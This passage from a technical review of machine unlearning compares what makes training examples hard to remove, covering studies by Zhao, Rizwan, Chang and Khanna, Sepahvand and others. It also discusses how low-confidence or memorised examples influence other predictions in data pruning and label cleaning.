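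Pushing up the closest rivals can also make a model produce fluent falsehoods. A real woman in the news had drowned after falling into cold water, but when prompted about her, the unlearned model output that she had taken her own life. A retrained model's answer might also be wrong, but a false claim about a real person's death is a poor result for a method that people might use to protect privacy.

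Compressing a model by rounding its weights to four bits can undo unlearning, but MASC's forgetting holds up fairly well. On the books, rounding raised recitation from 0 to 71 for one other method and from 0 to 49 for a second, while MASC stayed at 0.9. On the news articles, MASC's recitation rose from 1.1 to 5.8.

MASC's results on membership tests are less encouraging. On TOFU, a statistical test easily distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one (*p* ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷), although every other unlearning method did far worse. On the MUSE measure of privacy leakage, where values near zero are best, the original model scored −57 on the books, the model unlearned with MASC scored −49 and the retrained model scored 8. MASC almost eliminated recitation of the books, but the model still gave nearly as much evidence as before that it had trained on them.

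## Do these signals predict how hard an example is to remove?

RUM and PeriUn both rely on the idea that a network's confidence on an image indicates how hard the image will be to remove. Experiments that test this idea seem to contradict one another. Zhao and colleagues found that highly memorised images, which tend to have low mean confidence, are the hardest to unlearn. Rizwan and colleagues found no clear link between difficulty and distance to the decision boundary. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, argue that memorisation makes forgetting easier. The researchers removed different amounts of data and measured success in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

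### Groups of images sorted by memorisation

Zhao and colleagues ranked the CIFAR training images by memorisation score and made three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those closest to 0.5 and those with the highest. For each set, they retrained networks without it and tuned every unlearning method for the best tug-of-war score. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks classified 99.7% of the low group correctly, 73.6% of the medium group and 23.4% of the high group. The original network classified all three groups perfectly, so its accuracy was already close to that of the retrained networks on the low group but far from it on the high group.

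The table gives some of the tug-of-war scores. SCRUB trains the network to imitate the original network on retained images and to differ from it on the forget set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, untouched | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
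| NegGrad+ | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Most methods score lower as memorisation rises, but the untouched network's scores fall much further. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning closed 58% of the gap between the untouched network and a perfect score for the medium-memorisation group, and 69% for the high-memorisation group. On CIFAR-100, it closed 65% and 76%. Fine-tuning therefore closed a larger share of the gap for highly memorised images, which ended further from a perfect score mainly because they started further away.

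Accuracy on the forget set supports this reading. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the network still classified 99% of the low-memorisation group correctly but only 46% of the high-memorisation group. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the highly memorised images were the hardest to remove, because a retrained network would have got only 23% of them right. Counting only the network's errors would make these images look the easiest to remove.

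SalUn did best on the high group on CIFAR-10, which Zhao and colleagues call a reverse trend for methods that assign new labels. It lowered accuracy on the low group to 81%, below the retrained network's 99.7%, but the same aggressive forgetting worked well on the high group. The reversal didn't appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn's score fell from 0.96 to 0.54. It also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the researchers counted the images on which the unlearned and retrained networks gave different answers. SalUn disagreed with retraining on 6.0% for the low group and 8.0% for the high group.

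Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted images by mean confidence instead of memorisation score. The groups with the lowest confidence were the hardest to unlearn on CIFAR-10 and, with two network designs, on Tiny-ImageNet.

They identified a second source of difficulty, which they call entanglement. It measures how much the forget set and the retain set mix in the network's last-layer features, calculated as the spread within the two sets divided by the distance between their averages. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.95 on the least entangled forget set and 0.91 on the most entangled, while SalUn fell from 0.78 to 0.62. If a forget image and a retained image have nearly the same features, teaching the network a wrong answer for the forget image will probably also make it wrong on the retained one.

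Entanglement and memorisation are hard to separate in this experiment. The average memorisation score was 0.08 in the least entangled CIFAR-10 set and 0.39 in the most entangled, so memorisation may explain some of the extra difficulty of removing the most entangled set. But the two properties are different, because among the groups sorted by memorisation, the most memorised was the least entangled.

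### Removing one image at a time

Rizwan and colleagues argue that results for groups say little about a person who asks a company to delete one photograph. They trained ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, then removed single images with gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn. The reported significance levels imply about 1,000 removals for each method and dataset. They did not retrain any network without the image, and scored success with a weighted harmonic mean:

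$$\text{score} = \frac{\lambda U F}{\lambda U + F}$$

*F* is the change in the network's confidence on the removed image, *U* is 1 minus the change in its average confidence on test images, and λ balances the two. A high score should mean that the network forgot the image and kept its other abilities. The paper sets λ to |*F*|/|*U*|. If the researchers had recomputed λ for every image, λ*U* would equal |*F*| and the score would reduce to half the change in confidence on the removed image. Their reported correlations rule this out, so they presumably fixed λ in some other way.

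Those correlations also show that the score mostly measures how much removing an image damages the rest of the network. For gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, the score's rank correlation with the change in test confidence had an absolute value of at least 0.97 on every dataset. Its correlation with the change in confidence on the removed image ranged from −0.61 to 0.46. An image can therefore count as difficult even if the network forgot it quickly.

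Rizwan and colleagues plotted this score against each image's distance to the decision boundary and saw no clear relationship for any of the four methods. They estimated the distance in two ways, with DeepFool and from the last layer, and give no correlation coefficient for either. The last-layer result is weaker evidence than the DeepFool result because their formula generally doesn't give the distance to the boundary between two classes. The DeepFool result is also uncertain, since DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the true distance and ordinary networks place nearly every image very close to the boundary.

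How closely an image resembled the retained data also showed no relationship with difficulty. Four other indicators did track it:

- the loss of test performance when a method forces the network to change its answer on the image;
- the distance that the weights move, for every method except SalUn;
- the number of unlearning epochs, although the relationship was noisy and barely visible for some methods;
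- the result of a membership test on the image after unlearning, which was also noisy.

The loss of test performance had the strongest correlations, above 0.9 for three of the methods, but it is almost the same quantity as the score it predicts. All four signals are also known only after someone has tried to remove the image, which Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge makes them impractical for forecasting difficulty.

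*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) misreports these findings. It lists proximity to the decision boundary and similarity to the retained data (the "size of unlearning expansion") among the four factors that explain difficulty, but these two did not explain it. The list should have included the loss of test performance and the movement of the weights instead.

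Computing Zhao and colleagues' memorisation score involves no unlearning, so Rizwan and colleagues are wrong to object that the score depends on the unlearning algorithm.

### An argument that memorised data is easier to forget

Chang and Khanna study a network trained to a minimum of the loss. An unlearning method then takes steps that lower the loss on retained examples and raise it on the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the weights leave that minimum for good instead of drifting back to it.

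Close to a minimum, each example's gradient is roughly its own curvature matrix multiplied by the displacement of the weights. Whether that displacement shrinks or grows depends on whether the examples' loss surfaces curve in the same directions, a property called coherence. Suppose the losses of a retained example and a forget example curve only along the same single direction, with equal strength. The method gives the retained example a weight of 0.7 and the forget example 0.3, and the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1. Each step multiplies any displacement along that direction by 1 − 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.96, and after 100 steps only about 2% of it is left. If the forget example's loss curves along a separate direction instead, the retained example has no gradient there to offset the upward step, so the displacement grows by 3% each step and is 19 times as large after 100.

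Chang and Khanna extend this to steps that use random batches, and prove that the weights must leave the minimum beyond a certain threshold. Higher coherence raises the threshold, so the weights are more likely to stay. They connect coherence to memorisation through a simple data model, in which half of each input carries a signal that all examples share and the other half carries random noise. When the signal is weak, a small network uses the noise to fit its training examples. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the examples' curvatures hardly overlap and coherence is low.

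The theorem behind this last step does not fully support the conclusion. It gives upper bounds on two quantities whose ratio defines coherence, then compares the ratio of those bounds for strong and weak signals. That ratio is at most twice as large for strong signals as for weak ones, and a ratio of upper bounds need not rank the true coherence values correctly.

Chang and Khanna also tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They added random noise at three strengths to the images to encourage memorisation, trained the model to 100% accuracy, and then unlearned a tenth of the training set. The table gives the average loss on the forget set.

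| Unlearning steps | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 450 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 5.58 |

The loss rises fastest with the strongest noise, as predicted. The other two noise levels are hard to tell apart because at 450 steps their standard deviations are 2.3 and 1.3.

This experiment compares whole networks trained on different data, so it doesn't show that memorised examples within one network are easier to remove than typical ones. Confidence can't provide that comparison in the theory either, because the theory assumes every example's gradient is exactly zero at the trained weights, which rules out the differences in confidence that the other researchers rely on.

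Success here also means only that the loss rose. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so all three networks ended up with a higher loss than guessing would give, on images that a retrained network might mostly get right. Chang and Khanna defend the measure by noting that many researchers use it and that it correlates with privacy risk. Zhao and colleagues' results agree with theirs by the same measure, since accuracy fell most on the highly memorised group.

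### Privacy loss as a predictor

Neither of these groups had a theory that predicts how many steps it takes to remove an individual example. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, provide one for training with noisy gradient descent, which adds random noise to each update. They give each example a per-instance privacy loss, an upper limit on how distinguishable networks trained with it are from those trained without it. The limit is a sum over training steps, and each term grows with the size of the example's gradient at that step.

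Unlearning consists of further noisy training on the retain set. The number of steps *k* that is enough to remove one example is

$$k \ge A \ln\!\left(\frac{B\,P + C\,\varepsilon}{\delta - \varepsilon'}\right)$$

where *P* is the privacy loss and δ is how much difference from retraining we are willing to tolerate. The two ε terms reflect how far the original training was from settling down, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. If the ε terms are negligible, doubling an example's privacy loss adds 0.69*A* steps, exactly as many as halving the tolerance. Because the dependence is logarithmic, even an example with a very large privacy loss may need only a moderate number of extra steps.

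This theory connects privacy loss to confidence. Poorly fitted examples have larger gradients, so an image that the network stays unsure about for many epochs will usually accumulate a large privacy loss. Sepahvand and colleagues found a strong correlation between privacy loss and mean confidence, but their plot shows averages over 30 bins, which hides the scatter among individual images.

They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They made five forget sets of 1,000 images from the ranking by privacy loss, then fine-tuned the network on the retained images and counted the epochs until it came within 5% of a retrained network on three measures. These were forget-set error, a membership test, and a test that plants faint noise patterns in the forget images and checks whether the network still responds to them. Sets with higher privacy loss took longer on all three, with and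 without noise in training.

For forget sets of 600, 1,000 and 2,000 images, the set with the highest privacy losses also took longer to unlearn than the set with the lowest mean confidence. Mean confidence uses all 150 epochs, while privacy loss uses only 35 checkpoints but requires computing the gradient for every image at each one.

Another result helps explain why some forget sets take longer to remove. Sepahvand and colleagues matched up the equivalent neurons of the original network and a retrained one, then measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two in weight space. The rise was larger for forget sets with higher privacy loss. After fine-tuning, it shrank to about the level found between two separately retrained networks.

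The theory gives a number of steps sufficient to remove one example, but the experiments removed 1,000 at a time. When the researchers computed the existing bound for groups, it did not distinguish forget sets that they knew took different numbers of steps. Time to unlearn also depends on how far the original network's accuracy on the forget set is from a retrained network's. If a retrained network gets 98% of an easy set right, the original network, with 100% accuracy, is already within 5% of it and needs no epochs of unlearning.

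### Difficulty scores for language models

Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause of difficulty inside the model. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that most affects its answer to a given question. Their score, circuit-guided unlearning difficulty, works as follows:

1. Run an unlearning method on the forget set and find a small group of questions whose loss rises most and another whose loss stays lowest. Repeat with five random seeds and keep the questions that appear every time.
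2. Find the circuit for each group in the original model. These are the easy and hard reference circuits.
3. Find the circuit for each remaining question, and measure its similarity to both references, *s*ₑ for easy and *s*ₕ for hard.
4. Compute (1 − *s*ₑ) / ((1 − *s*ₑ) + (1 − *s*ₕ)).

A question with similarities of 0.6 to the easy circuit and 0.8 to the hard one scores 0.67, which is fairly hard. Cheng and colleagues used this score to choose easy and hard forget sets to replace the standard one in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured success by how little the model's answers overlapped with the answers to forget, on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over four unlearning methods, success was 57.8 on the standard set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. The model also lost slightly more of its other knowledge when it unlearned the hard set.

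The reference groups came from one unlearning method, but the hard set was also harder for the other three, which suggests that the methods share some source of difficulty. Connections near the input were more common in the easy circuits, and connections near the output in the hard ones. The score didn't depend on question length.

Cheng and colleagues present this as a prediction made before unlearning, although finding the reference circuits requires several unlearning runs. They report only one success figure for the original model, 22.0, so we can't tell whether the hard questions began with greater overlap. They also did not check whether the model's confidence on each question would have predicted difficulty equally well.

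They compared their score with one from *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which counts an example as hard if its probability barely moves after a small change to the weights. The correlation was −0.27, although two measures of difficulty should agree about which questions are hard.

Scores might disagree partly because "hard" can mean that removing an example takes many steps or that it damages the model's other abilities. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German, then used gradient ascent to remove some of its training examples. Removing examples unlike the rest of the data took more steps but hardly affected translation quality. Removing ordinary examples took fewer steps, but translation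 quality fell quickly.

Baluta and colleagues compared the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. For each removed text, they divided its loss by the sum of its loss and that of a reference text, then averaged this ratio over many reference texts. They measured success as the logarithm of the retrained model's average minus the logarithm of the unlearned model's. If the average is 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.25 for the unlearned one, the difference is 0.69, which means that the unlearned model still predicts the text too well. A negative difference means that it has forgotten too much, which a rise in loss alone wouldn't show.

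They also found that gradient ascent on ordinary examples removed similar training examples but barely affected similar texts outside the training data. This explains the damage to translation and fits Chang and Khanna's idea that overlapping examples are hard to separate. The number of steps fits less well, because their theory predicts that an unusual example should take few steps to remove.

### What counts as removal

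The table lists the study designs. All but one of the studies that judged difficulty against a retrained model found that memorised or low-confidence data was harder to remove. The exception is the translation experiment, where the result depended on whether difficulty was measured by the number of steps removal took or the damage it caused.

| Study | Data removed | Measure of success | Retrained model for comparison? | What was harder |
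|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 images | Tug-of-war score | Yes | Highly memorised images |
| Sepahvand and colleagues | 1,000 images | Epochs to approach retraining | Yes | Images with high privacy loss |
| Baluta and colleagues | Translation examples | Exposure and translation quality | Yes | Unusual examples by steps, ordinary ones by damage |
| Rizwan and colleagues | One image | Change in confidence, balanced against test damage | No | No link with boundary distance |
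| Chang and Khanna | A tenth of the training set | Loss on the forget set | No | Data with less noise |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sets of questions | Overlap with answers to forget | Only for a separate measure | Questions with deeper circuits |

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims. They propose "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples, so that the model matches one retrained without them. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so that the model matches one that never saw any example of it. The tug-of-war score measures untraining, although Zhao and colleagues call it unlearning.

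Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a training set of shapes from which someone removes two circles and a star. An untrained model still recognises the circles because many others remain, but gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. An unlearned model gets every circle and every star wrong. Untraining and unlearning coincide only if the forget set contains every example of the concept. Privacy requests call for untraining, while removing a dangerous ability calls for unlearning. The frequency experiments of Krishnan and colleagues, in which common facts were harder to remove, concern unlearning.

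Forcing a model to misclassify one example achieves neither untraining nor unlearning. If someone deletes one ordinary photograph of a cat, untraining requires almost no change to the model, while unlearning the concept of a cat requires the model to stop recognizing cats altogether.

The size of the forget set therefore changes which images take work to remove. Deleting a whole class means removing even the most typical cats, although each has a memorisation score near 0. Rizwan and colleagues note that methods which move the decision boundary have done well in such cases, and that this doesn't contradict their finding about single images. Moving the boundary is a reasonable way to remove a class but is rarely needed to delete one photograph.

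### The same example can be easy and hard

Logistic regression shows how the two standards can reverse the order of difficulty. Suppose we retrain without an example and its margin is then *m*. At that point the loss on the retained data is at its minimum. To make the model undecided about the example, we have to reduce its margin from *m* to 0, which raises the loss on the retained data. Near the minimum, the loss rises like a quadratic, and the cheapest move that does the job raises it by

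$$\text{damage} \approx \frac{m^2}{2h}$$

where *h* is the example's leverage, computed from the retained data only. The higher the leverage, the less harm the move does. The table applies this to the rare, ambiguous and typical examples from the earlier calculation for logistic regression.

| Example | Confidence before removal | Margin before removal | Margin after retraining | Change needed to match retraining | Damage from making the model undecided |
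|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, well fitted | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.34 | 2.61 | 0.001 |
| Ambiguous | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Typical | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 0.03 | 8.3 |

The rare example needs the largest change to match retraining, and the typical example needs almost none. The order reverses when the examples are pushed to the boundary, which does the most damage for the typical example and by far the least for the rare one. The approximation is rough for such large moves, but the differences are big enough that the order should hold.

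The rare and typical examples also have the same confidence and margin, so neither signal can predict difficulty by either standard unless leverage is roughly equal across examples. This may partly explain why Rizwan and colleagues saw no relationship between their score and boundary distance, since the score mostly measured damage, which depends heavily on leverage. It also suggests why Zhao and colleagues and Chang and Khanna could both be right about memorised data.

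### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would apply every measure of removal success to the same examples. Researchers could choose about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for which mean confidence and memorisation score are not closely correlated, including rare images that the network fits well and ambiguous ones that it seldom fits. They would remove some images individually, some in random groups, some together with their near-duplicates, and finally a whole class.

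Each removal has to be compared with networks retrained without the removed images. For single images, networks trained on random subsets can serve as references for many images, as in Feldman and Zhang's procedure. For groups, 20 forget sets with 10 retrained networks each would take 200 training runs, or about a day at seven minutes per ResNet-18. The tests should include the unmodified network as one of the methods, and should run every method both with one fixed setting and with settings tuned for each forget set. Zhao and colleagues tuned for each set, which a company could not do without a retrained network.

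For every image, the researchers would record four results:

- how far the network's confidence on the image is from the retrained networks', before and after unlearning;
- how much the confidence fell;
- how many steps this took;
- how much accuracy the network lost on other images, compared with the retrained networks.

They could then check how well mean confidence, final confidence, boundary distance and privacy loss predict each result. The most informative comparison is among images that start equally far from the retrained networks. If those with low mean confidence end up further away after unlearning, low confidence marks examples that resist removal. If there is no difference, mean confidence predicts only how much there was to remove.

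## Do low-confidence examples matter more to other predictions?

An image can be hard to remove from a network yet have little effect on how the network classifies other images. Difficulty of removal mostly concerns self-influence, an image's effect on the prediction for that same image. Shrinking a training set, cleaning it or tracing a model's answer to its sources requires knowing about cross-influence, an example's effect on other predictions. Several methods use low confidence or a small margin as a guide to cross-influence, but some keep the examples they find and others delete them.

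### One outlier and nine tabbies

Suppose we train logistic regression to tell cats from dogs, with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.1. Nine identical photographs show a tabby cat, and one shows a dog mislabelled "cat". Each of these ten photographs has a single feature with a value of 1. The tabbies share one feature, and the mislabelled dog has a different one. The correctly labelled dogs have other features, so they don't affect the weights on these two features. The weight *w* on a feature that *m* photographs share satisfies λ*w* = *m*(1−*p*), where *p* = 1/(1+*e*^(−*w*)) is the confidence on those photographs. The table shows what happens when we delete photographs and retrain.

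| Deleted | Confidence on the deleted photographs, before | After | Confidence on new tabbies, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled dog | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.964 |
| One tabby | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| All nine tabbies | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The dog has the lowest confidence and the largest self-influence of any photograph, but deleting it doesn't change the model's predictions for the tabbies. Deleting one tabby has little effect, even though the model's predictions for new tabbies depend entirely on the nine tabby photographs together.

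Real photographs share features, so a photo of a dog mislabelled as a cat usually makes the network more likely to call other dogs cats, which means its cross-influence is harmful. A correctly labelled photo of a rare breed may have the same low confidence but help the network classify other dogs of that breed. Confidence alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish harmful examples from helpful ones.

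### Deleting memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested how much memorised images matter by deleting those with a memorisation score above a threshold and retraining, then comparing the result with deleting the same number at random. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting a random 32% lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang think random deletion does less damage because most randomly chosen images are easy and add little.

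The difference per image is small. The deleted third of ImageNet holds about 410,000 images and the test set holds 50,000, so the network lost one correct test prediction for roughly every 240 memorised images deleted, compared with one for every 315 random images.

They then searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

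| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the training image and the test image looked alike. When the influence exceeded 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. Most of the affected test images depended on one training image, as Feldman's long-tail argument predicts for rare kinds of image that appear only once in the training data.

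Feldman and Zhang deleted the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 images or 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall and from 72% to 45% on the 888 affected test images, which account for nearly all of the overall loss. They did not report a random deletion of the same size. As a rough comparison, networks trained without a random 15,000 images were about 3.8 points less accurate, so deleting 1,015 at random would probably lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point. However, Feldman and Zhang chose the deleted images for their effect on this particular test set, so the loss might be smaller on other new images.

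These results show that some memorised images strongly affect other predictions, but not that most do. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images have a memorisation score above 0.25, and at least 94% of them belong to no pair. Some of the rest may help with kinds of image that the test set lacks, and others may help many test images slightly. Still, a training image that strongly affects its own prediction rarely has a large effect on any one test image.

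### Deleting typical images

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, got a different result on ImageNet. They estimated influence from a finished network without retraining, using the formula

$$I(x,z) = \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on an example with respect to the weights and *H* is the Hessian. Self-influence is the case where *x* and *z* are the same example. To make this practical for large models, they kept only the directions of weight space in which the loss curves most. They then deleted equal shares of the images with the highest and the lowest self-influence and retrained a ResNet-50 each time. Deleting the low-scoring images hurt accuracy more. They suggest that typical images give the network a basis for generalising, and that this is worth more than memorising unusual ones.

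Schioppa and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Feldman and Zhang's. If deleting the most memorised images lowers accuracy more than deleting random ones, deleting the least memorised should lower it less. Schioppa and colleagues present their result only as a plot and don't compare it with random deletion, so it's hard to say how large the conflict is.

The two scores also measure different things. An image that the network never fits has a large gradient, and so a high self-influence in this formula, but a low memorisation score. Schioppa and colleagues found mislabelled and cluttered pictures among the images with the highest self-influence, and deleting mislabelled pictures may do no harm. The amount deleted could also matter, because the lowest-scoring images tend to show one object filling the frame, and deleting a large share of them may remove whole groups of similar images,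 as with the nine tabbies.

Another experiment by Schioppa and colleagues shows that the most typical examples can be nearly useless for training by themselves. They scored 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web by self-influence and trained translation models on only the lowest-scoring pairs.

| Sentence pairs kept | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All | 17.8 |
| 14%, chosen by simple filtering rules | 22.6 |
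| Lowest 10% by self-influence | 30.8 |
| Lowest 5% | 30.3 |
| Lowest 1% | 19.6 |

The high-scoring pairs included mismatches, such as two unrelated English sentences, so deleting them helped. The lowest-scoring 1% were clean but very short, like "Statistics Switzerland" and its German equivalent, and gave the model little to learn from. The scores measured how strongly each new pair would have changed a model trained on a separate, cleaner collection, so they were not strictly self-influence.

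Influence scores for single examples are also unstable. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, deleted one image at a time, and measured the change in loss on each test image. They repeated this from different random starting weights. The scores from two starts had a correlation of 0.04, and the top tenths of the two rankings shared 19% of their images, when chance would give 10%. Influence functions did no better, with a correlation of 0.02. Retraining once without an image therefore mostly measures random differences between runs. Feldman and Zhang avoid this problem by averaging over thousands of networks.

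### The area under the margin

Deleting low-margin images can also improve a network. In 2020, Pleiss and colleagues proposed the area under the margin, an image's logit margin averaged over the training epochs. Suppose a correctly labelled cat has margins of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 over five epochs, and a dog labelled "cat" has margins of −4, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The averages are 4.4 and −0.8. The dog's average is low because, for most of training, training on correctly labelled dogs raises its "dog" score faster than its own gradient raises its "cat" score.

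A low average could also belong to a difficult but correctly labelled image, so the method needs a cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues find one by adding a class that doesn't exist:

1. Pick a random group of training images about as large as an average class, and give them all an invented label. With 100 real classes, this is one image in 101.
2. Train the network on everything, and stop before the learning rate first drops, while it has memorised little.
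3. Average each image's margin over the epochs, and find the value that 99% of the invented class fall below.
4. Treat every other image below that value as mislabelled.
5. Repeat with a different random group, to check the images that served in the invented class.

The images in the invented class have nothing in common, so the network can learn their label only by memorising each one. Their margins therefore show what margin to expect for an image whose label the rest of the data doesn't support. On CIFAR-100, the method deleted 13% of the training images and test error fell by 1.2 points. On WebVision50, a collection of web images in 50 classes, it deleted 17% and error fell by 1.6 points.

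Pleiss and colleagues deleted 13% of CIFAR-100, or 6,500 images, and overall error fell. Feldman and Zhang deleted less than a sixth as many, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Both experiments deleted images that networks find hard, but Feldman and Zhang picked images that they already knew helped with particular test images, while Pleiss and colleagues picked images whose margins looked like those of wrong labels. Some of the 6,500 images may still have been rare and correctly labelled, with the harm to a few kinds of test image hidden by a larger benefit to the others.

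### Keeping the examples with the largest early errors

Data pruning often deletes the images that are easy for the network. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite scored each image a few epochs into training by the length of the vector of differences between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over several networks. For the cat photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the differences are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042, so the score is 0.20. With the label "dog", the score would be 1.22. When they deleted the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores, test accuracy rose slightly.

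That result suggests that confident images are largely redundant on a clean, balanced dataset. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tested the score on data with misleading correlations. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across combinations of class and background. The table shows this accuracy for networks trained on all the data and on various 10% selections. The last row is Fazla and Hashemi's method.

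| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| 10% with the largest early errors | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| 10% with the smallest early errors | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| 10% chosen with two cumulative losses | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Keeping the images with the largest errors worked far better than keeping random ones on Waterbirds and the coloured digits, but far worse on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, two other benchmarks with misleading backgrounds or objects. Fazla and Hashemi cite a 2025 study by Dharmasiri and colleagues that also found that pruning by early error doesn't reliably give high worst-group accuracy.

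### When confidence reflects the background

Fazla and Hashemi explain these results with a theorem about very wide networks, whose training is close to that of a linear model. Let α be the share of training examples in which the misleading feature agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the misleading feature and the real one. If

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then, for some time at the start of training, the average margin is positive on every example where the misleading feature agrees with the label and negative on every example where it doesn't. The corresponding losses are below and above log 2, or 0.69, the loss from tossing a coin. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, it only has to be about 1.1 times as strong a signal as the bird. At 60% it would have to be 5 times as strong.

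Under this condition, a very unusual waterbird photographed on water gets a low early loss, while an ordinary waterbird on land gets a high one. The theorem covers any score that rises with the loss, and Fazla and Hashemi name early error, cumulative loss and the area under the margin as examples. Cleaning Waterbirds with the area under the margin might therefore delete many of the correctly labelled waterbirds on land, which are the most useful images for training the network not to rely on backgrounds.

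Their own method calculates two cumulative losses for each image:

1. Train one network, giving more weight after each epoch to the images with the lowest loss. This pushes it to rely on the easy feature, such as the background.
2. Freeze that network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to its output. The second network gains little by relearning the background, so it learns more about the bird.
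3. Average each image's loss over training, separately for the two networks.
4. Split the images into those with high and low loss in the background network, and keep a random choice of the high group, up to 10% of the data.
5. If there is room left, fill it from the low group, choosing evenly across the range of loss in the bird network.

Most of the images this method deletes are ones the background network predicts confidently. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.8 points compared with training on all the data, while average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On the coloured digits, both accuracies rose.

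Estimates of self-influence have the same problem. Influence scores are a standard way to find mislabelled images, and Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, tried using them to find images that go against a misleading correlation, such as a seagull in a desert. In four datasets, usually fewer than 25% of the images they picked out by self-influence were of that kind. Their explanation is that a seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so by the end of training the network has learned enough about seagulls that it doesn't depend much on that one photograph. A dog labelled "cat", however, contradicts what the network has learned about dogs.

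Jung and colleagues got better results by measuring self-influence after only five epochs, in a network they had trained to rely on the easy feature. The images with high self-influence would then also have low confidence. They continued training the biased network for a short time using the highest-scoring images, which made it less biased. A high early score can therefore identify examples that help other predictions, but a mislabelled image would also score highly, so deciding whether to keep or delete these examples requires some information about the labels.

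### Loss and influence in a model we can solve

We can calculate how an example's confidence relates to its effect on other predictions in one setting, logistic regression on Cui's random data, where every example has almost the same leverage. Removing one example there moves the weights by a squared distance proportional to (1−*p*)², where *p* is the example's confidence. Loss is −log *p*, so this influence is also a fixed function of the loss. The squared distance is 100 times as large for an example with a confidence of 0.5 as for one with a confidence of 0.95.

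In this setting, a new example's features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average squared change in its score equals the squared distance the weights moved. The least confident training examples therefore change other predictions the most. This is the best theoretical support for using low confidence as a guide to cross-influence.

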